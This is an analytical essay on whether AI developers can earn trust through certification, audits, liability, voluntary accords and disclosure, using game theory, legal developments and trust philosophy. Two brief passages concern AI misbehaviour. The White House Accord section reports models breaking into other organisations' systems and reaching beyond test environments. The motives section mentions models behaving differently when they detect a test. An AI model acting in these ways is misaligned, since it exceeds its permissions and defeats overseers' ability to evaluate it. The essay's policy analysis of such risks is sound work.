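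*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, identifies several weaknesses in the standard. It doesn't define "AI agent", so a company can largely choose what it submits, and the certificate may cover a different agent from the one a buyer is offered. The company also chooses its auditor. Most seriously, AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. Its founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

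This reply is stronger the more of the risk AIUC keeps. According to the podcast, the insurance runs through Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. If other insurers there carried most of the losses while AIUC collected fees for testing, AIUC would have less reason to be strict. Those insurers would then have to monitor AIUC, which would be as hard for them as for any other outsider.

AIUC-1 does little so far to reward the developers of frontier models. It certifies a particular agent for a particular use, and the company selling the agent has often built it on another developer's model. Because the standard includes checks on suppliers, some pressure could pass up the supply chain to that developer, as it did with SOC 2. But business customers would mostly ask about risks to themselves, such as data leaks and mistaken payments.

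### Legal protection for developers that pass

Legislators could offer a further reward by making developers that pass an independent check harder to sue. The idea draws on *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and that companies left to regulate themselves answer to nobody. In their scheme, a government sets targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight. The government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the targets, because developers would otherwise hire the most lenient one.

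American bills call these private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). California's SB 813 was originally meant to encourage developers to use them. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises an early version under which private bodies would have certified AI systems, and certification could have protected the developer in civil lawsuits. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A certificate would have given the developer a legal presumption in its favour, which the person suing would have had to overcome.

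The bill changed a great deal in the legislature. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a version with two sets of voluntary standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one that required "demonstrable outcomes". A seven-member commission would have written both sets. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field in which companies use AI.

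Governor Gavin Newsom signed a more modest law on September 9. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither the commission nor the outcome standard. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for designating IVOs, and no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer can therefore use the audit as evidence of care, but a court can still find the developer negligent. Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which, according to CIO Dive, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

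Illinois legislators went further than California's. In May 2026 they passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year to check that they comply with the bill. Developers must also publish summaries of the findings, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Virginia ordered a study of whether to create a framework for IVOs. Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for IVOs, welcomed the study as a first for any state. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that Connecticut approved a pilot programme in June. Legislators in Minnesota and New York also introduced bills.

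In June, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The July text of their bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), still included licensed IVOs. A mandatory check is closer to what Hadfield and Clark proposed, but it is no longer a market reward for good conduct.

### What restaurant hygiene grades did

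The best-known evidence that customers can reward safety comes from restaurants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades, based on hygiene inspections, to display to customers. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. People who favour public ratings have cited the result ever since. It seemed to show that a simple grade had changed customers' choices, led restaurants to improve their hygiene and reduced illness.

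The claim that the grades reduced illness has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) collected more hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness was unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway. When they ran the same analysis on other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

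This removes the best evidence that diners' attention to the grades made anyone healthier, though diners may still have paid attention to them. Inspection scores rose, but that could reflect cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors.

It should also be easier for customers to reward good conduct in restaurants than in AI. Diners choose often, can walk to the place next door, and get sick themselves if they choose badly. A company that has built its software around one AI model may need months to switch, has only a few comparable suppliers, and may never learn that the model harmed someone else.

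### Whether investors and AI buyers respond

Venture-capital investors say they value responsible AI, but few rate their firms as good at assessing it. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports a survey of 56 such investors between September 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, as did 83% of those with more than five years' experience. But only 14% rated their firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good", and 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house. By comparison, 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance issues in general, as the survey's research lead, Oliver Nixon, wrote in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*.

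These percentages represent only about 41 people who expected responsible companies to do better and 8 who rated their own risk assessment as good. Even in a random sample of this size, the 73% figure would have a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The organisations behind the survey promote responsible investment, and one of them offers training in it. Most importantly, the survey measured what investors believe. Showing whether they turn down careless companies or pay more for careful ones would require data on actual deals, and investors who cannot assess the risk would struggle to do either.

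The pressure may come from the pension funds, foundations and other large institutions that venture-capital firms raise money from. About half of the respondents expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised money. But these institutions lack expertise too. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* describes a separate survey in which only 19% of respondents thought they had enough expertise to develop a responsible approach to investing in data and AI.

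There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 that AI buyers choose suppliers by their safety record, and most of it comes from people with something to sell. Sigman writes that business customers increasingly ask about AI governance when they assess suppliers, and Nixon writes that large companies are making responsible AI a condition of purchase. BlackLine presumably got its certificate because it expected customers to value it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite surveys by Bain and IBM in which companies that invest in responsible AI can adopt the technology faster, but this benefits the companies' own operations and doesn't show that customers reward careful suppliers.

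None of this shows that a certificate helps a supplier win contracts or charge more. A good test would compare how suppliers' sales changed after certification with how sales changed at similar suppliers without a certificate. Consumers give less reason for optimism, since Americans have been using chatbots more even though they still distrust the companies that make them.

### Harm to people who are not customers

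Even a perfect certificate would do little to protect people who never bought the product, though much of the harm could fall on them. A bank buying a coding agent has good reason to ask whether it leaks account data, but much less reason to ask whether the underlying model could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million and would prevent $2 million of expected harm to its customers and $100 million of expected harm to everyone else. Fully informed customers would pay at most $2 million for it. The developer would lose at least $8 million by adopting the safeguard, although society as a whole would gain $92 million.

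Supporters of market rewards reply that the law can make the developer pay for harm to others. If victims could recover their losses in full, the safeguard would also save the developer $100 million in expected damages, and adopting it would be an easy decision. Insurance would make the incentive more immediate, because a manager who ignores a lawsuit that might come in ten years would still have to pay a premium due in January. If the law made insurance compulsory, a developer that no insurer would cover could not operate.

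The reply works well for harms of moderate size that someone can trace to a particular developer, but not for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but bankruptcy caps the developer's own expected loss at $10 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Insurance can raise the cap, but insurers limit what they will pay under any policy, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt them too.

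In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger risk, so the developer would pay for that risk while it could still afford to. But judges and juries would have to estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened, and a developer whose first serious accident was a catastrophe would have paid nothing in advance.

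Liability gives developers a financial reason to avoid harming outsiders, and legal protection for certified developers weakens it. That protection would be worthwhile only if the private verifier looked for harm to outsiders at least as carefully as a court would. California avoided this conflict by leaving developers liable, but its law gives them little reason to seek an audit.

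## Two cases against relying on voluntarily earned trust

Most outside checks on AI developers exist only because the developers agreed to them. Some critics think that developers will be less careful whenever caution puts them at a disadvantage to a rival, so only law can keep them careful. Others think that even thorough checking does not show how a company would behave in a situation that has not yet come up, which is what outsiders most need to know.

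### The competition argument

A developer that spends three extra months testing a model gives its rivals three months to win customers, staff and investment. If it expects them to use that time, it has a reason to test less. Its rivals have the same reason, so all of them may end up less careful than any of them wanted to be.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe this as a game between two developers, each of which can be careful or hasty. They use letters for the payoffs, but numbers are easier to follow. Suppose a developer earns the following:

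| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 6 | 0 |
| Developer is hasty | 8 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns 2 more by being hasty. The same is true for the rival. This creates what economists call a collective action problem, in which both are hasty and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had been careful.

Trust makes no difference in this version of the game. Even a developer that is certain its rival will be careful earns 8 by hurrying and only 6 by being careful, so an audit that proved the rival's good conduct would not change what the developer does.

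Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: each developer thinks the other will probably be careful.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both are careful.
- Low exposure: a careful developer loses little if its rival hurries.
- Low advantage: a developer gains little by hurrying while its rival is careful.
- Shared downside: both do badly if both hurry.

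Trust starts to matter once the other conditions have changed the payoffs enough. Suppose customers turn against a developer that hurries when its rival is careful, so that it earns 5 instead of 8. The developer now earns more by being careful if the rival is careful (6 against 5), but still earns less if the rival hurries (0 against 2). It should be careful if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. An audit that raised its estimate from 50% to 80% would change its decision. If a developer that was careful alone also earned 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to one half.

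More rivals make this harder. Suppose a developer has five, and each is 90% likely to be careful, independently of the others. The chance that all five are careful is only 59%. If one hasty rival is enough to spoil the result, the chance of a good result is back below the two-thirds threshold.

A law can change the payoffs directly. Suppose a regulator in the original game fines every hasty developer 3. A hasty developer then earns 5 if its rival is careful and loses 1 if its rival is hasty. Being careful is better in both cases, so neither developer has to trust the other. Any fine above 2 would have this effect, or above 4 if the regulator caught only half of the offenders.

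Drug companies, like AI developers, gain by being first, but they do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

The argument depends on a real advantage in going first, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may not exist. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's mistakes, and often do better. Developers also deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats this year can expect retaliation next year. But if AI progress became fast enough, the race would be more like a single round, and retaliation would come too late. The model also assumes that everyone can see who is being careful. In practice, companies can be careless without meaning to, and agreements are often vague about what counts as a breach.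 Outside checking could help a good deal with that.

Some developers accept the basic argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and worsen the risks of AI.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI of any kind. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

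- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
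- An independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports.

The wording about breaking into other systems followed several embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

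It also had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed that by December 31 each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls, and that by January 31, 2027, it would have minimum internal standards for those controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The last commitment is less firm, since each company "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

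Outsiders should be able to check easily whether a company hired an auditor by December 31, but it will be much harder for them to learn what the auditor found. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the Accord doesn't specify who counts as independent. Stan also points out that the Accord sets no date for auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline even if its auditor didn't report until 2029.

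In terms of the game, the Accord mainly affects trust. Each signatory knows that the others have made the same promises, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which should help them learn what the others are doing. But the Accord does little to reduce the reward for haste. It sets no penalties and covers only six American companies, leaving out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer. Breaking a public promise to the president could still hurt a company, because his administration is a large customer and can make trouble in other ways, but that pressure would last only as long as he cared about the promise.

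Other industries' experience suggests that sanctions matter. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes. Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, relied on its members' commitment to a set of principles. In 2000, the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident, has a better reputation. It inspects power plants and spreads good practice, and it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. Two cases can't prove that sanctions matter, and nuclear operators had an unusually strong shared interest, since one more accident could have ruined them all. At the moment, though, the Accord looks more like Responsible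 Care.

### What binding rules require

Three sets of rules illustrate what the law adds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties.

| Instrument | Main duties | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
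|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an internal checking team and board oversight | An outside auditor, with no date to finish | None |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new frontier models; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Not required, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |
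| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Not required | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Test the most powerful models; assess and reduce their risks; protect them from theft; report serious incidents | The code generally calls for independent evaluation, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

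The European code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. But the duties in the Act still bind Meta, so it has to show by other means that it complies. The European Commission has had the power to fine such companies since August 2026.

The laws are weaker than the Accord on outside audits. The Accord's signatories have promised one, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires it. Illinois's SB 315 would require yearly audits. SB 53 mainly makes a developer's own published promises enforceable. The state can penalise a developer that ignores its safety framework, but the developer wrote the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and gives its reasons.

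The American fines are also small for companies of this size. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September, which is 30,000 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53. The fine alone would not deter a developer that expected to gain even a small part of such a sum by releasing a model early. The maximum European fine is more serious, at $1.2 billion for a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue. A company found to have broken the law could also lose customers and face lawsuits, so the total deterrent is larger than the fine. Still, a law that binds every developer can leave much of the incentive to hurry in place.

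### The defence of voluntary schemes

Supporters of voluntary schemes argue first that they are faster than legislation. A law about frontier models may be out of date before it takes effect. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. The Accord's signatories gave themselves three months to hire auditors.

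They also argue that developers understand the technology better than regulators do. Askell and colleagues take this seriously. Regulators who cannot judge how dangerous a system is may be too strict or too lenient, and badly designed rules can increase the risk to the public. Companies can also move to countries with weaker rules, and governments may then compete to attract them.

Voluntary practice can also give legislators something to copy. Anthropic published the first of the modern safety frameworks in September 2023. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, and the following year SB 53 made publication a legal duty in California. By then legislators could see from existing frameworks what developers could reasonably do. Avin and colleagues had expected something like this in 2021, when they argued that their mechanisms would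 make well-targeted regulation possible. They noted that the EU's draft rules already included incident sharing, audit trails and outside auditors.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that competition can push developers towards care. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. This could plausibly reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, because skilled researchers are scarce and some of them care a great deal about safety. But this is Amodei's account of his own company, and it doesn't show that rivals who take an interest in a practice keep it up when it delays a product.

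The speed of a voluntary promise is an advantage only if the promise changes what companies do. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes regulate themselves to keep the government from doing it. Reactions to the Accord show that the same document can serve either purpose. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails in Washington, the Accord could delay the law that its text mentions.

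### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei set out his own idea for such a law on November 30, 2026. His proposal has five elements:

- requirements for developers to assess the risks of their models
- testing and auditing
- independent evaluators embedded inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement
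- wider measures to pace the development of frontier AI

The speed limits could include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The government would also have the power to block risky training. Amodei does not want a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He reports that Anthropic has started to follow parts of the plan voluntarily.

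A compulsory wait directly addresses the competition argument. A developer that waits 90 days alone falls 90 days behind, but if all developers covered by the law have to wait, none of them loses its place to another.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. For example, a rule that costs every developer $20 million a year would be a minor burden for Anthropic but could put a start-up out of business.

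Sacks had made a more specific objection in October, to an earlier bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, because computing power gets cheaper and a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. But legislators can raise the threshold, or exempt small companies as California did in SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

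Some people who want regulation are suspicious of Amodei's role in designing it. The political communication scholar David Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition between unrestrained companies is likely to produce terrible results. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

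This criticism is a good reason for legislators to take advice from people who do not work for developers, but a weaker reason to reject the proposal. In the game above, a developer that sincerely wanted to be careful would ask for a law that bound everyone, itself included, but so would a market leader that wanted to burden smaller competitors. Amodei's support for regulation is consistent with both motives, so his critics and supporters can read the same essay and each become more convinced of their own view.

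### What checks reveal about motives

Amodei makes one promise that no auditor could verify. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." An auditor could find out whether Anthropic has a procedure for stopping and who has the authority to use it. But the promise is about what the company would do in a situation that has not arisen, possibly with enormous sums at stake and different leaders in charge.

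OpenAI made a similar promise in 2018. It said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Outsiders could not test this promise either.

The second case against earned trust is that the decisions that matter most are rare, and outsiders can learn little about how a developer would make them from much of what it does in between. The mechanisms that Avin and colleagues propose mostly do not address motives.

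Imagine a company is equally likely to be principled or opportunistic. Both kinds release a model when its safety tests go well, so an outsider who sees ten releases after ten good results learns nothing about which kind it is. Then a test goes badly, and the company gives up a profitable release. Suppose a principled company would do this 95% of the time and an opportunistic one 20% of the time. An outsider who saw the decision should be about 83% confident that the company is principled.

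Now suppose the opportunistic company knows that an auditor is watching and will tell the public, so it holds back 80% of the time. The same decision should now leave the outsider only about 54% confident. The auditor has much improved the company's conduct but made good conduct much weaker evidence of good motives. Models that behave differently when they detect a test create a similar problem. Closer monitoring can't show an outsider how the company acts when nobody is watching.

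Outsiders can learn something about the company's motives. An organisation's decisions depend on who has power in it, how it pays its managers and what happens to staff who object, and outsiders can investigate all of these. Avin and colleagues mention clear policies against punishing whistleblowers as one way for developers to show that they deserve trust. If the head of safety can block a release and the chief executive cannot overrule that, outsiders need to know less about the chief executive's character. But boards can rewrite such rules, so outsiders still have to ask what the board would do under pressure.

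### Trust and mere reliance

Philosophers disagree about how much motives matter to trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours, for example, could rely on his punctual daily walk to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. For Baier, trusting people means depending on their good will and accepting that they could hurt us. We can rely on people we do not trust, for instance because they fear getting caught.

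By this standard, an audit backed by penalties mostly produces reliance. A customer who believes a developer tests its models only because an auditor is watching does not trust the developer, even if the customer is right to use its products.

Baier also suggests judging whether a trusting relationship is healthy by asking whether it would survive if each side knew why the other kept to it. If the public learned that a developer was careful because its staff believed the risks were serious, people would probably rely on it more. If they learned that it was careful only until its next share sale, they would want to know when the sale was, because they could not count on its care afterward.

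Russell Hardin's account, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), requires less good will. He argues that we trust people when we think their desire to continue a relationship with us gives them a reason to take our interests into account. He calls this "encapsulated interest" because their interests come to include ours. A developer can be trustworthy in this sense without being kind. A bank that renews a large contract every year has grounds for trusting its AI supplier, because the supplier wants the next contract.

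Hardin's account works well for regular customers but badly for bystanders. If someone uses an AI model to harm a bystander, the victim may have no relationship with the developer, in which case the developer has nothing to lose by disappointing them. The account also gives less reassurance when one decision is worth more than all future dealings. A developer that thought a single breakthrough would put it permanently ahead of its rivals would have much less incentive to protect its relationships, for the same reason that cooperation breaks down in a race with only one round.

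In *A Question of Trust* (2002), her BBC Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill is more concerned with whether people place their trust well. She argues that societies should worry less about restoring trust and more about whether people and institutions are trustworthy. She is also wary of excessive checking, which she compares to pulling up plants to see how their roots are growing. Professionals who must meet constant targets and inspections may learn to serve the inspectors at the expense of their patients or pupils. For AI developers, this is a reason to prefer auditors who can use their judgement and ask awkward questions to long checklists.

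O'Neill also observes that we need trust only where we lack guarantees. Whether checking a developer's conduct produces trust or replaces it therefore depends on what the check covers. If an auditor confirms that a developer ran a particular test, outsiders no longer have to trust the developer about that test, though they have to trust the auditor. They still have to trust the developer about everything the auditor did not see, and the developer's record on the audited points is some evidence about the others. This evidence is stronger if the developer did not know in advance which points the auditor would examine.

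### Whether reliance is enough

One reply to the second case is that the public does not need to trust AI developers in Baier's sense. In *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005), Karen Cook, Hardin and Margaret Levi argue that people in modern societies cooperate mostly because institutions protect them, and only occasionally because they trust each other. Savers rely on a bank without knowing whether its managers are honest. They know that deposit insurance will cover most of their money, that supervisors inspect the bank and that fraud can lead to prison. It would be strange to demand better character from AI developers than from banks.

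The reply also has a practical advantage. Outsiders are unlikely to agree on whether Amodei or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is sincere, but they can make much more progress in establishing whether an auditor had access to the right records.

But the banking example works because safeguards such as deposit insurance, which pays out after a fraud, protect people even if the bankers are dishonest. Nothing comparable could undo the release of a model that helped someone start a pandemic, and fines and lawsuits would come too late. Bank supervisors also know roughly what a failing bank looks like, whereas an AI developer may be the first to encounter a new kind of danger, and for a while its staff may be the only people who know about it. No rule written in advance would tell them exactly what to do.

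Reliance with safeguards therefore works well for routine conduct that auditors can observe, such as testing models, securing their weights and reporting incidents. It works much less well for a rare, irreversible decision that a developer makes on its own judgement. The government could take some of those decisions away from developers. If it could block a risky training run, as Amodei proposes, the public would depend less on his promise to stop and more on officials, who would have to recognise the danger in time and resist pressure from companies and from their own superiors.

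## Whether honest developers gain by disclosing

A developer could publish evidence about its own conduct before an auditor or official asks for it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers with good products have a strong reason to disclose evidence of their quality, and that sellers with mediocre products then have to follow. If the argument holds for AI, honest developers gain by disclosing, and customers can treat silence as a warning.

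### The unraveling argument

Suppose the quality of developers' products varies evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. A developer can prove its quality or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If every developer stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay 50. Every developer above 50 would then gain by proving its quality (one at 80 would gain 30), so they all disclose.

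Buyers now know that anyone still silent is between 0 and 50, so they pay silent developers only 25. Developers between 25 and 50 therefore disclose too, which lowers the price buyers pay silent developers to 12.5, and so on. In the end only a developer at exactly 0 has no reason to disclose. Economists call this unraveling.

Unraveling stops early if disclosure costs something. Suppose it costs 10 and every developer below some quality threshold t stays silent. The average quality of the silent developers is t/2, so buyers pay them that much. A developer at the threshold earns the same by disclosing as by staying silent, so t − 10 = t/2 and t = 20. Developers below 20 stay silent and receive 10.

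The process also stops early if some buyers don't notice when a developer is silent. Suppose half of all buyers assume that a silent developer is average and pay it 50. A silent developer then gets t/4 + 25 on average. This equals t − 10 when t is about 47, so nearly half of all developers stay silent. Their average quality is about 23, but buyers pay them about 37 on average.

The table gives the quality below which developers stay silent, for different costs of disclosure.

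| Cost of disclosure | All buyers notice silence | Half the buyers ignore silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33 |
| 10 | 20 | 47 |
| 30 | 60 | 73 |
| 50 | 100 (nobody discloses) | 100 (nobody discloses) |

The best developers still gain by being honest unless the cost is very high. But a developer at 45 in the second row would lose slightly by being honest if the cost were 10 and half the buyers were inattentive.

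### Proof and attention in the AI market

The unraveling argument assumes that sellers can prove their quality, but AI developers can prove only narrow facts about a model, not that it is safe. Much of what they publish is also unverified, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue limits the trust it earns. A careful developer at 80 may therefore be unable to convince buyers that it is above 60.

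Buyers also have to believe that a silent developer has something to hide. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye showed that a seller can get away with withholding bad news if buyers think it may have no news at all. The incentive to disclose good results therefore also discourages AI developers from looking for bad ones. A developer that suspects its chatbot encourages delusions can choose not to test for this, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a developer that never thought of the problem.

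Even a long system card shows only the tests that the developer chose to include, and among its readers, only specialists are likely to notice what was left out. Large business customers can send every supplier the same questionnaire and see who declines to answer a question that a competitor answered. Consumers have no such routine, and many have no opinion of particular developers.

### How people respond to silence

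In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unraveling argument in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to another player, the receiver, or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess. The sender earned more when the receiver guessed higher, whatever the true number.

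If unraveling worked perfectly, receivers would assume that a silent sender had a 1, and senders would reveal every higher number. In practice, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent. Senders seemed to know this, because they withheld more when they expected receivers to guess high, and their expectations were accurate on average.

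A small amount of credulity among receivers is enough to give senders a reason to hide low numbers. Suppose senders hide every 1 and 2 and show everything else. Receivers who understand this will guess 1.5 on average when they see nothing, so a sender with a 2 does better to show it. If receivers guess 2.5 instead, that sender does better to hide it.

Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback about the numbers they had not seen. This is a bad sign for AI, because a customer who overlooks a missing safety test will usually never learn what the result would have been. The setting was also much simpler than a real market, where a buyer may not know there is a number to ask about.

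The same thing seems to happen when people spend their own money. Film studios sometimes withhold a film from critics until it opens, usually because they expect bad reviews. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), the economists Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 widely released films and estimated that withholding a film from critics raised its American box-office revenue by 20% to 30%. Studios choose which films to withhold, so some of the difference may have other causes. Still, the result suggests that audiences didn't fully treat missing reviews as bad reviews.

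Honesty did much better in an experiment reported in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025). The experiment studied markets where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't, as often happens with car repairs. Four sellers competed for four customers. Sellers could let a language model decide the price and treatment, and in some versions they chose its objective, such as serving only the seller or maximising the total benefit to both sides. When customers could see the objective, sellers who had chosen the total benefit won most of the business, and the market became more efficient. The efficiency gains disappeared when the objective was hidden.

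Customers in this experiment could compare sellers side by side, saw the sellers' real objectives, and bore the risk of their own choices. An AI developer that publishes a statement of its model's values meets at most the first of these conditions.

### The cost of a frank system card

In the worked example, disclosure cost every developer the same amount. For AI developers, the losses from disclosure depend on what they have to admit and who reads it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where it is weak, while a competitor that says little avoids this exposure.

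Suppose two developers each discover that their chatbots give dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 2,000. One publishes the figure while it works on a fix, and the other says nothing. If a patient is hurt, the first developer's own document shows that it knew about the danger and was still selling the product. The second developer is easier to defend, although its silence may not protect it completely, because a court can order it to hand over internal records. But the patient first needs enough evidence to bring a case, and a developer that never ran the test would have no results to hand over.

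Disclosure can also help in court. A clear warning gives users a chance to protect themselves, and a developer can point to it as evidence of reasonable care. This defence is stronger against customers, who could have read the warning, than against a bystander who never used the product. It is also stronger if the developer fixed the problem. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that a risk that a developer documented but did not address can harm it more than one it never acknowledged.

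*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) notes that developers may cite security or privacy to defend limited transparency. This argument is much stronger for some facts than for others. Publishing the exact wording that defeats a safeguard would help attackers, but reporting that testers defeated it in 12 of 100 attempts would mostly help everyone else.

Careful developers may have more to disclose than careless ones. A team that spends six months attacking its own model will probably find more flaws than a team that spends a week, so if both report honestly, the first team's model can look worse. To compare the reports, a buyer would need to know how hard each team looked.

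Legislators could make disclosure less risky for developers by letting them report dangerous details to a regulator in confidence, or by limiting how plaintiffs can use voluntary safety reports in court. But confidential reports don't help a developer earn public trust, and limiting the use of voluntary reports in court could leave victims unable to prove their case. A narrower rule would protect developers when they report a flaw but leave them fully liable for failing to fix it.

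### Sharing incidents

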